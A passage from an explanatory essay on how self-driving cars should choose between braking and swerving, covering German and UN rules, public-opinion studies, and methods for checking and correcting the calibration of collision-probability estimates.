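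Davnall also considers a pedestrian who steps in front of an empty car on a straight road with flat verges. Before swerving, the car would need to rule out a hidden ditch in the verge and uneven grip. The pedestrian might also jump the same way. These are good reasons to doubt an estimate that swerving is low-risk, but they don't show that swerving is always riskier than braking.

### How often the planner has to be wrong

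Suppose a planner recommends swerving in many encounters like the running example. When its estimates are right, swerving lowers expected harm by 0.010. When they are wrong, the cyclist's true collision probability is 0.12, and swerving raises expected harm by 0.030. A fleet that always brakes then has lower expected harm if more than a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. If fewer are wrong, braking by default causes more injuries than it prevents.

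The answer changes if more people are in the lane. With five pedestrians at a risk of 0.030 each, the total risk of braking is 0.150. Braking would have the lower expected harm only if the cyclist's collision probability exceeded 0.30, and the uncertainty around an estimate of 0.04 will rarely include values that high. But the count can also be wrong. Davnall points out that a car's sensors view a crowd from the side and can miss people standing behind others, so what looks like one person on the pavement may be three.

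### The case for regulated choices

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair want the public to settle such conflicts through regulation. Hölzer reviews the method they propose in their 2025 book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Under this method, a policy has more support the better it reflects public preferences and fits established moral theories, with human rights as the tiebreaker. On age, for example, Moral Machine participants favoured the young, but 61.1 percent of participants in a smaller study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray chose equal treatment when it was an option. Moral theories also conflict on age, so the tiebreaker is the human right to equality, which means cars should ignore age.

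In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair allow a car to turn away from a larger group towards a smaller one, but not to use a person as a means of saving others. They would forbid, for example, steering a small car with one passenger into the path of an empty car with failed brakes, even if that were the only way to stop it from hitting five pedestrians.

A strong argument for this approach is that public rules could keep a manufacturer from quietly deciding whom to endanger through a technical setting, such as the exponent in the Munich planner. Paulo and Kirchmair also recognise that software needs precise instructions and that regulation must account for probabilities. Hölzer objects that they barely explain how it should do so, after setting probabilities aside when they defended trolley cases.

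Hölzer argues that braking should be the default in crash scenarios. To justify a swerve, the system would have to estimate the added risk reliably, but other road users, including some it hasn't detected, may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, the system also has to account for loose surfaces, obstacles and the risk of a rollover. Hölzer adds that most trolley-like situations would result from someone's unlawful behaviour, and questions weighing the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger.

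The argument from uncertainty is stronger, because the argument from fault doesn't apply to a pedestrian whom another car has knocked into the road. Hölzer also claims that braking is the most effective way to follow the book's overarching principle of reducing risk. However, he gives no figures, and in the running example swerving has the lower estimated risk. His final principle is that braking "must be the default response", but elsewhere he limits this to the period until developers can manage the uncertainties adequately. He works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate and doesn't speak for the company. The connection matters because, as Davnall notes, an emergency stop also gives designers a reasonable legal defence.

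Hölzer found what looks like a serious mistake in the book's evidence. Paulo and Kirchmair report that when participants in Bigman and Gray's study could choose equal treatment, 81.6 percent still preferred to save more lives and 17.9 percent chose equality. According to the study's supplementary data, these figures are reversed. If Hölzer is right, the book loses much of its support for its claim that most people want cars to save the larger group. That wouldn't show that people want cars to brake, because a preference for treating both groups equally doesn't determine where a car should go.

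### German and international rules

In 2017, a German government commission published an ethics code for automated driving that addresses these choices. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021) summarise its main recommendations in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*. Programmers should not decide in advance to prefer one person's life to another's, and personal characteristics should play no part. People should take priority over animals and property, and cars should not sacrifice uninvolved people.

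The last recommendation seems to favour braking in the running example, because the cyclist is in no danger until the car turns. But Robinson and colleagues point out that the code does not make clear who counts as involved. A pedestrian on the pavement might be involved from the start, or only once the car decides to swerve.

The code prepared the way for Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023). The Act requires an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions, which Hölzer paraphrases:

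- The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority.
- If the unavoidable harm is to one human life or another, it must not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

A planner that estimated people's ages and steered towards the younger, sturdier person would probably violate the third condition. The conditions include no rule for comparing a 30 percent chance of hitting one person with a 4 percent chance of hitting another, or for deciding whether the number of people counts. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* accordingly refers to the Act's "(non-)regulation" of dilemmas.

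United Nations Regulation 157 comes closer to making braking the default. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car under certain conditions while a human stays ready to take over. Hölzer reports that such a system may swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users. The swerve also must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

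To apply these conditions, the car still has to estimate whether swerving is at least as safe as braking. Its estimates can't rule out a collision from swerving, so someone has to decide whether a probability of 0.04 is low enough. In practice, the regulation makes braking the default unless good evidence supports swerving. This seems better than a fixed rule, because the car can still use a lane when there is good reason to believe it is empty.

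### Braking also puts people at risk

Braking in lane by default is still a moral choice. Robinson and colleagues call braking alone "in itself a policy" that has to stand up to scrutiny, and ask whether it would be right to hit a child in the road when the car could have swerved into a wall. If the car's occupants would probably survive hitting the wall, the default protects them by putting the child in greater danger. Developers who choose this default are responsible for that result, even though the software doesn't compare people's risks at the time.

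Braking, like swerving, can put someone new at risk, since a sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision if a car is following closely. The harm is usually smaller, though. If the car behind has the same mass and hits at a relative speed of 4 m/s, each car's delta-v is only 2 m/s. A motorcyclist has much less protection, so the default is less attractive when one is following closely.

As Krügel and Uhl argue, a default for emergencies also does not resolve the choices that cars make in ordinary traffic, such as how much room to leave a cyclist.

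### When the car should brake

The Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?*, a press release about one of the studies described below, says that the car needs no information about probabilities to follow this default. That is true of the choice between braking and swerving, but the car still has to decide whether there is an emergency, because braking hard for every pedestrian on the pavement would make it useless and dangerous.

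Let *p* be the probability that the car will hit someone if it doesn't brake. If the threat is real, braking averts a net harm *b*. If it isn't, braking is a false alarm with a cost *c*, measured on the same scale as the harm values. Braking is better when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{c+b}$$

Suppose that one unneeded hard stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision with a harm value of 0.05, so *c* is 0.0005. If *b* is 0.10, the threshold is 0.0005/0.1005, or about 0.005. The car should therefore brake even when the chance of a collision is only 1 in 200. The traffic behind changes the threshold considerably:

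| Situation | Cost of a false alarm *c* | Harm averted *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody behind | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Car at a normal distance | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Car very close behind | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.048 |

Unnecessary gentle braking does less harm than an unnecessary emergency stop, so the vehicle can start braking gently at a lower estimated probability of collision. Gentle braking also gives the sensors more time to collect data.

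A low threshold produces many false alarms. If a car brakes hard in 1,000 encounters in which *p* is exactly 0.005, about 995 of the stops are unnecessary. The unnecessary stops cause about 0.5 expected serious injuries, and the five necessary ones prevent about the same number. Passengers would notice hundreds of unnecessary stops and might never experience a necessary one, so developers face pressure to make the car less sensitive. Uber's one-second delay before braking shows that a crude remedy for false alarms can be dangerous. If developers raise the threshold to 0.05 for comfort, they are effectively treating an unnecessary stop as more than ten times as harmful as it is in this example.

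The default is also vulnerable to errors in low probabilities. If the system computes 0.003 when the true value is 0.01, the car doesn't brake although it should. Probability dilution can cause the same mistake by pushing the computed probability below the threshold when the person's position is most uncertain. In Tempe, the software's wrong predictions would have kept a braking default from triggering until the last moments.

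### What people want the car to do

In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested whether people accept braking in lane as a default. In the first of two online experiments, 872 people read about an automated car that could brake in its lane and risk hitting a pedestrian, or brake and swerve and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement. The probability of hitting the pedestrian was 20, 50 or 80 percent, and the probability of hitting the bystander was 50 percent or unknown.

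When the pedestrian's probability was 20 percent and the bystander's was 50 percent, nobody chose to swerve. Even when both were 50 percent, participants found staying in lane more acceptable than swerving. When the bystander's probability was unknown, about 70 percent preferred to stay. But Mobility Lab reports that when the pedestrian was in greater danger than the bystander, 66 percent wanted the automated car to swerve, and 75 percent wanted a human driver to.

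The Society for Risk Analysis also reports that more than 85 percent chose to stay in lane. If Mobility Lab's figure is right, this can't be the average for all the known risks. With groups of equal size, the average would be only 78 percent even if everyone in the other two groups chose to stay. The 85 percent may refer to the case of equal risks. The average for known risks would then be about 73 percent, close to the 70 percent for unknown risks.

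Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying in lane as a reasonable default even when it doesn't minimise expected loss. They also found that probabilities affected judgments considerably when both were known, and less when one was unknown. Together with Mobility Lab's figures, this suggests that people treat braking as a default that most would abandon when they know that swerving is less likely to hit someone.

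The second experiment asked 766 people to judge the car after they learned what had happened. If the car had stayed in lane, the outcome didn't affect their judgment of what it should have done. If it had swerved, about 40 percent preferred swerving when it hit no one, but fewer than 20 percent did when it hit someone. A manufacturer can therefore expect more blame if a car hits someone after swerving than if it does so while staying in lane. This is a practical reason to make braking in lane the default, but not a moral one, since a bad outcome doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

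People's preference for the default may depend on uncertainty. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, each choice killed one person for certain, and about a quarter of participants sacrificed the pedestrian whether or not the car was already heading that way. The number of people at risk also matters. Meder and colleagues' scenario had one person on each path, but Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which few people supported staying in lane when ten pedestrians were ahead. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* likewise found swerving more acceptable when four lives were at stake against one than when it was one against one.

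In the study described earlier, Krügel and Uhl had people position an automated car between two other road users. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle, and any collision killed everyone involved. When one car held five people and the other held one, participants placed the automated car about 61 steps from the fuller car, according to the fitted results, compared with about 50 for the middle. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the deadlier one less likely. Imagining themselves inside the automated car made no significant difference.

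The result probably isn't due to confusion, because 92 percent of people in a follow-up knew that the middle was safest. But the participants may be better than average at reasoning about probabilities. According to Krügel and Uhl's preprint, only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly and entered the study.

### What public judgments can justify

People who share the road with automated cars have a good claim to help decide what risks the cars may impose. Surveys can show which rules these people would accept and where they disagree. The results can also inform value judgments, such as whether endangering a bystander is worse than failing to avoid someone in the lane.

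But a majority can be wrong, and Hölzer warns against inferring what is right from what people judge to be right. Krügel's dissertation reviews further objections, namely that surveys record preferences without the arguments for them, that some of those preferences may be racist or otherwise unacceptable, and that most participants have little experience of automated cars. Because some preferences may be unacceptable, the German code's ban on using personal characteristics is a sensible limit.

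Answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask. In Bigman and Gray's study, the share who preferred to save people of high social status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 percent when participants could choose equal treatment. Robinson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 10 percent of participants said they would push someone off a footbridge to save five others, but 63.3 percent did so in virtual reality. If people are more willing to redirect harm when a situation feels real, written surveys such as Meder and colleagues' may overstate support for staying in lane. But virtual reality may also make people act less thoughtfully, so their actions there aren't necessarily a better guide than survey answers.

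People can reasonably say how many unneeded stops they would accept to prevent one serious injury, which helps set the ratio of *c* to *b*. Their judgment can't establish whether the encounters a car rates at 0.005 end in a collision 1 time in 200 when it doesn't brake.

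## How calibration is measured and corrected

To check whether encounters that a car gives a collision probability of 0.005 end in a collision 1 time in 200, developers have to collect many such encounters and count the collisions. They can use standard methods to make this comparison and to correct the probabilities if they are wrong. Several of these methods come from fields such as weather forecasting, where the events are far more common than collisions. If developers use them carelessly, a system can score well even though it is wrong about the few encounters that matter.

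### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability. For each bin, it plots the share of cases in which the event happened against the average stated probability. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than stated.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the distance from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

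$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|o_b-\bar p_b\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of cases in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of cases, *o*<sub>b</sub> is the observed frequency and *p̄*<sub>b</sub> is the average stated probability. Because bins with few cases get little weight, the ECE can be small even when the system is badly wrong about rare dangers. Suppose the system correctly gives 9,900 encounters a collision probability of 0.001 and gives another 100 a probability of 0.10, but 30 of those 100 end in a collision. The ECE is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, although the system understates the risk by a factor of three in the 100 more dangerous encounters.

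Bins of equal width cause similar trouble. A bin from 0 to 0.1 mixes encounters rated 0.001 with encounters rated 0.09, so it can't show whether the car's estimates are accurate near a braking threshold of 0.005. Bins with limits at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 separate these encounters, but the bins for higher risks contain few cases.

### The Brier score and log loss

To compare two systems, statisticians give every forecast a score. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the stated collision probability in encounter *i*, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there wasn't. Over *N* encounters, the Brier score and log loss are

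$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-C_i)^2,\qquad \text{LL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big[C_i\ln p_i+(1-C_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating its true belief. For the Brier score, this follows from a short calculation. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

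The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

The same formula makes the Brier score a weak test for rare events. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision. A system that always predicts a collision probability of zero scores 0.001, and one that always predicts the true rate scores 0.000999. The scores differ by only 0.1%, although the first system is useless to a planner.

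Log loss separates the two systems clearly. A single collision to which a system gave zero probability makes its log loss infinite, however well it did elsewhere, while stating the true rate gives a log loss of about 0.0079. Log loss is also more sensitive than the Brier score to smaller mistakes. Stating 0.0001 when the true rate is 0.001 worsens the expected log loss by 18 percent and the expected Brier score by less than 0.1 percent. When localisation uncertainty was too low in the dense-crowd simulations by Serfling and colleagues, understating the prediction uncertainty gave a Brier score 36 percent higher than overstating it, but a log loss eight times as high.

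Software usually replaces a probability of zero with a tiny floor value to keep the log loss finite, and the floor then determines the score. The system that always estimates zero has a log loss of about 0.014 with a floor of 10<sup>−6</sup> and 0.035 with a floor of 10<sup>−15</sup>. One wrongly recorded collision can also dominate the result. Developers should therefore report the floor and examine the worst cases individually.

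### Coverage of prediction regions

Collisions are scarce, but every encounter shows where the other road user went. Developers can therefore test the prediction model far more often than they can test collision probabilities. They draw a region that should contain the true position with a stated probability, such as 95 percent, and calculate its coverage, which is the share of cases in which it does:

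$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathbf{y}_i\in R_i\right]$$

Here **y**<sub>i</sub> is the true position, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the region, and the bracket equals 1 if the position is inside the region and 0 otherwise.

For a bivariate normal prediction, the region is an ellipse. Its size is a Mahalanobis distance *d*, the distance from the predicted position measured in standard deviations. If the prediction is right, the share of true positions within distance *d* is

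$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

If errors in estimated position follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 39 percent of true positions fall within one standard deviation of the estimate, 86 percent within two and 99 percent within three. An ellipse meant to contain 95 percent of true positions extends to 2.45 standard deviations. If the actual errors are 1.5 times as large as stated, that ellipse contains only 74 percent of the true positions.

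A system can have good coverage and still give the wrong collision probabilities. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, 5 percent of the predictions were much worse than stated, which more than quadrupled the collision probability. A 95 percent interval based on the stated errors would still contain 96 percent of the true positions, so the system would pass the test. The test checks only how often the true position falls inside the interval, but a small collision probability depends on how often it falls far outside.

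### Rescaling the probabilities

The simplest correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. Developers take encounters that they didn't use for training and choose two numbers, *a* and *b*, that minimise the log loss of a corrected probability *p*′:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A value of *b* below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards 0.5, which is the usual correction for overconfidence. The number *a* multiplies all the odds by the same factor.

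Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. In the running example, the cyclist's collision probability rises from 0.04 to 0.17 and the pedestrian's from 0.30 to 0.40. Multiplying these by the harm values gives a risk of 0.085 for the cyclist and 0.040 for the pedestrian, so the car now brakes. The correction has made the cyclist's risk the greater of the two, although the pedestrian still has the higher collision probability.

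A correction that suits one part of the probability range can fail badly in another. The same values of *a* and *b* turn a probability of 0.001 into 0.03, so a car with a braking threshold of 0.005 would stop for almost everyone. Developers therefore need to fit the correction in the range where the car makes its decisions. Rescaling also treats all encounters with the same estimated probability alike. If the system estimates 0.04 for a cyclist in plain view and for one half hidden behind a van, both estimates get the same correction, even if only the second was wrong.

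### Training a predictor to be calibrated

Developers can also change the loss used to train the prediction model. Most networks that predict normal distributions are trained by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is log loss for continuous quantities. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) argues that this mainly improves the predicted position and does little for the spread. As a general explanation this is doubtful, because the negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule and is lowest on average when the spread is right. But a network that has partly memorised a small training set makes smaller errors there than on new data, so it can easily learn too small a spread.

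Their alternative compares whole distributions. At each time step, the training software computes the squared Mahalanobis distance *D* for every pedestrian and estimates a smooth curve *F̂* for the share of distances below each value. It compares this curve with *F*, the curve that the formula above implies, at *k* points *c*<sub>j</sub>. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|\hat F(c_j)-F(c_j)\right|+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\boldsymbol\mu_i-\mathbf{x}_i\right|$$

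The second term is the average distance between the predicted positions **μ** and the true positions **x** of *N* pedestrians. Without it, a model could satisfy the first term with very inaccurate predictions, as long as its regions were correspondingly wide. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers tested the method on ETH and UCY, two public collections of pedestrian recordings, which they divided into four scenes. The networks observed each pedestrian for 3.2 seconds and predicted the next 4.8. Averaged over the scenes, Social-LSTM, one of the networks, had the following coverage:

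| Region | Correct coverage | Standard training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 94% |

With standard training, the smallest region contained too many true positions and the largest too few. Most errors were smaller than predicted, but large errors were much too common, which is the worst pattern for estimating small collision probabilities. The new training roughly halved the miscalibration, but about 6 percent of true positions still fell outside a region that should contain 99 percent of them.

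Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 comparisons across four networks and four scenes. The effect on planning was less consistent. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues inserted a simulated robot into the recorded crowds and gave its planner either the old or the new predictions. With the new predictions, the robot reached its goal more often in ten comparisons, less often in five and equally often in one. Each scene provided only 44 to 108 test runs, so many of these changes amount to one or two runs. The largest gain, from 71 to 85 percent in one scene, is better evidence of a benefit.

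A network can become better calibrated but less accurate. On the ETH scene, the new training reduced the calibration error of a network called DSTIGCN from 0.157 to 0.060 but raised its average position error from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. The robot reached its goal in 91 percent of runs, up from 80 percent, but took about twice as long. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute the larger position errors to the small amount of training data. When they trained the network on the other three scenes, the new method raised the position error only from 0.93 to 1.01 metres. However, with either method, predictions were less well calibrated on average for a scene that the network hadn't trained on.

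### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction takes the size of a region directly from past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, apply it to highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Their method has four steps:

1. Set aside *S* recorded encounters that played no part in training. Chugh and Dorn used 685.
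2. For each one, compute how far the true position was from the prediction, in stated standard deviations.
3. Sort these scores and take the one with rank ⌈(*S* + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable share of misses. For a 5 percent share, this is the 652nd smallest of the 685.
4. For each new prediction, draw a region that extends that many standard deviations from the predicted position.

The guarantee holds if the new encounter is of the same kind as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 686, so the chance that it is no larger than the 652nd smallest old score is at least 652/686, or 95.04 percent.

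Chugh and Dorn tested two versions of their model on 2,747 new samples, predicting five seconds ahead. The predicted regions contained the true position in 95.7 and 95.4 percent of cases. The second version combines several separately trained networks. Its regions were about a fifth narrower at nearly the same coverage, which makes them more useful to a planner. Rescaling the stated standard deviation first made almost no difference, because doubling it halves every score and leaves the final region the same.

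The stated coverage applies to each moment separately, so the chance that a vehicle leaves at least one of these regions during the five seconds can be well above 5 percent. The guarantee also depends on new encounters resembling the old ones, and they may not in another city or after a software update. A region doesn't show which positions inside it are more likely, so it doesn't provide the collision probability needed to calculate expected harm. It therefore suits a planner that keeps out of reachable sets better than one that compares expected harms.

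### What average coverage can hide

The 95 percent coverage target is an average over all scenes, so a system can meet it and still fail in every dangerous scene. Suppose 1 percent of scenes are dangerous and the predicted region misses the true position in all of them. If the region contains the true position in 96 percent of the other scenes, overall coverage is 0.99 × 0.96 = 95.04 percent.

One remedy is to calibrate different kinds of scene separately. Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, did this for four kinds of driving in nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of real traffic. They counted a prediction as successful only if the true position stayed inside the region throughout. With a target of 95 percent, the results were:

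| Scene | Coverage | Average region |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 93.7% | 657 m² |
| Intersection | 95.8% | 1,312 m² |
| Roundabout | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Normal driving | 99.0% | 529 m² |

Coverage is close to the target except in normal driving, where the regions are larger than necessary. The scenes labeled "roundabout" show places where vehicles pick up and drop off passengers. The measure is generous because the predictor suggests several possible paths, and the researchers count a success if the region around any of them contains the true path.

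The size of the regions is a bigger problem. A square of 1,312 m² has sides of 36 metres, so a car that had to avoid such a region could hardly enter an intersection. Lowering the target to 80 percent reduces the area to 303 m², but up to one path in five then falls outside the region. Shu and colleagues also estimate that, at the 80 percent target, predictions remain usable for 3.9 of their eight seconds in normal driving but only 1.1 at intersections. That may accurately reflect how unpredictable intersections are, but 1.1 seconds is too short for planning.

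Calibrating by type of scene helps only if developers can define the dangerous type in advance. They can label intersections, but not scenes in which a pedestrian will step out. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by calibrating by outcome. Their monitor uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input, to judge from a camera image whether a planned trajectory is safe. The threshold for raising an alarm is set using only past trajectories that led to a collision, so the many safe trajectories can't mask failures to warn of a collision. The monitor also gives more weight to past scenes that resemble the present one.

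They tested two models, Qwen and Cosmos, on 15,321 images from difficult scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. The target was to flag 90 percent of the trajectories that would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds:

| Method | Unsafe trajectories flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | False alarms on safe trajectories (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 5% / 39% | 0.3% / 2% |
| Shared threshold, weighted by similarity | 71% / 67% | 15% / 12% |
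| Separate thresholds, unweighted | 78% / 81% | 28% / 30% |
| Separate thresholds, weighted by similarity | 90% / 88% | 52% / 45% |

The shared threshold fails in the way the invented example suggests. The third row is more worrying, because separate thresholds should reach 90 percent if the test scenes resemble the calibration scenes. They probably fell short because Marques and colleagues deliberately tested the system on scenarios that were new to it, which a car will sometimes face too. Weighting by similarity corrected the shortfall in this test, but the researchers found that the results were sensitive to the method's settings, and its guarantee also requires new scenes to resemble the old ones.

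The false alarms would make the monitor hard to use. About 16 percent of the test images showed an unsafe trajectory, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If one trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 500 or 600 would be justified.

### Calibration for different groups of people

The same averaging can hide errors about groups of people, as it does when a harm model ignores age. Suppose a system gives 1,000 encounters a collision probability of 0.04, and 40 of them end in a collision. The system's point on the reliability diagram is then on the diagonal. But suppose 900 of these encounters involve adults, with a true rate of 0.035, and 100 involve children, with a true rate of 0.085. If the cyclist in the running example were a child, the planner would use the 0.04 estimate and swerve towards her, although the true rate for children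 is above 0.06, the point beyond which braking is better.

Most of the evidence concerns detection, which happens before any probability is estimated. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Another cited study found a higher miss rate for people with darker skin, and 2.8 percent lower precision for them in low light. A third found larger gaps between groups at night, though it used fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset.

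Their own study is much larger, with about 195,000 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, and it compares poses. The eight detectors tended to miss people who had their legs together or their arms straight, or whom the camera saw from the side. The side view matters most, because people crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. Hidden legs also caused more misses than a hidden head. The most accurate detector missed 5.6 percent of people at one common setting. A hidden knee raised its miss rate by almost 7 percentage points, and a hidden nose by about 2.5.

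Khoshkdahan and colleagues don't report results for wheelchair users, and they describe earlier work as focused on age, gender and skin tone. The finding about hidden legs is concerning because a wheelchair can hide the lower body and changes a person's outline. But only a direct test can show how often detectors miss wheelchair users.

These studies count misses in single images. A car takes many images a second and may also have lidar, so it will often detect a person it missed a moment earlier. The gap in misses between groups could be smaller over a whole encounter than in single images. It could also be larger, if whatever makes one image difficult, such as darkness, affects all of them. If the system misses someone throughout the encounter, rescaling the probabilities it gave for the people it detected can't correct that.

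Correcting the probabilities separately for each group requires the car to recognise the group. A car can easily detect darkness, and driving more cautiously at night wrongs nobody. To correct for skin colour or age, the car would have to classify people from camera images, which raises the same objections as using age in the harm value. Developers can avoid this by using group labels only in testing, then improving the detector or its training data until the gaps between groups close. While a gap remains, they could also apply the correction for the worst-served group to everyone, though the car would then drive more slowly.

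### The trajectory the planner picks

A planner tends to choose a trajectory whose risk it has underestimated, and this effect can be large when there are many candidates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose 1,000 trajectories are equally risky, and each risk estimate is typically off by a factor of 2. The errors are independent, and their logarithms are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of ln 2, about 0.69. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations below the average, and exp(3.2 × 0.69) is about 9. If the vehicle chooses the trajectory with the lowest estimate, that trajectory will typically look about nine times safer than it is, even though the estimates as a group are neither too high nor too low.

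The effect is smaller when the errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, only the part that differs between trajectories influences the choice, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times as large:

| Correlation between errors | How much safer the chosen trajectory looks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2 times |
| 0.99 | 1.25 times |

The shared part of the error is still there, but selection doesn't make it worse.

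The remedy mentioned earlier is to move a low estimate towards the typical value, and how far to move it depends on how much the true risks vary compared with the errors. Suppose the typical risk is 0.010, the chosen trajectory has an estimate of 0.001, and the true risks vary as much as the errors do. If both are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is halfway between 0.001 and 0.010 on that scale, or about 0.003.

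A reliability diagram of all candidate trajectories can miss this bias. Most of the very low estimates come from quiet streets, where they are correct, and they can mask the mistakenly low estimates for trajectories the planner picked on busy streets. Developers therefore have to check calibration on the trajectories the planner chose.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, build this into conformal prediction. They used 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In each session, a planner generated 15 trajectories and the procedure selected one. For 150 of the sessions, they compared the selected trajectory's predicted clearance (its smallest distance from any other road user) with the clearance in the recording. They used the differences to calculate a correction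 to subtract from future predictions, so that the actual clearance would be at least the corrected prediction in 90 percent of sessions.

The correction was 1.43 metres when the prediction used only one expected future, and 0.03 metres when it used the average clearance over the worst 10 percent of sampled futures. In the other 150 sessions, the corrected clearance held in 93.3 percent of cases with the first method and 96.7 percent with the second. The second method also guaranteed a clearance of at least zero for 87.3 percent of trajectories, compared with 68.7 percent for the first. The 1.43 metres includes ordinary prediction errors, and Chang and Ahmed didn't compare selected trajectories with rejected ones, so it isn't a measurement of the optimizer's curse. The recorded road users also couldn't react to the selected trajectory.

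The correction is valid only for the trajectory-selection procedure it was calibrated on. When Chang and Ahmed selected trajectories mainly by predicted clearance, their choice differed from the planner's in about 90 percent of sessions. A developer who changes how the planner chooses trajectories therefore has to recalibrate, even if the prediction model stays the same.

Calibration is also harder when the car acts on the estimates, because its decisions change the situations it meets next. Chang and Ahmed also ran 50 simulations in which their method could overrule the planner as the car drove, and it did so in about 7 percent of the decisions. The collision results didn't change, and the average smallest clearance rose only from 1.22 to 1.24 metres, which could be chance. This version didn't use the safety correction, and the researchers claim no guarantee for it. To get one, they would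 have to calibrate on complete drives with the method switched on.

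## Checking estimates against crashes that are rare or prevented

All the checks in the previous section compare forecasts with outcomes, so developers need a large enough sample of outcomes. Collisions are too rare to provide one quickly. A good planner makes the shortage worse because it brakes or steers away when it predicts a collision.

### How many encounters a check needs

Suppose the system gives *n* separate encounters the same collision probability *p*. Even if *p* is correct, the share that end in a collision will vary by chance. The typical size of that variation as a fraction of *p*, called the relative standard error, is

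$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

A relative standard error of 20 percent requires *n* = (1 − *p*)/(0.04*p*) encounters. With a forecast of 0.001, that is about 25,000 encounters, of which about 25 would end in a collision. When *p* is small, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of collisions, so the precision depends on how many collisions there are.

| Stated probability | Encounters for a 20% error | Encounters for a 10% error |
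|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 225 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 2,475 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 24,975 | 99,900 |
| 0.0001 | 249,975 | 999,900 |

An error of 20 percent is still large, since two standard errors either side of a probability of 0.001 give a range from 0.0006 to 0.0014. The encounters also have to be independent. A planner that updates ten times a second makes 50 forecasts in a five-second encounter, but they count as little more than one because they share an outcome. If developers want separate checks for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, by day and by night, in plain view and half hidden, they have 12 groups and need about 300,000 encounters in total at a probability of 0.001.

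In the running example, it would take about 384 comparable swerves to distinguish the cyclist's 0.04 probability of being hit from the break-even value of 0.06 by two standard errors. Nobody would run that test deliberately, because the cars would hit about 15 cyclists.

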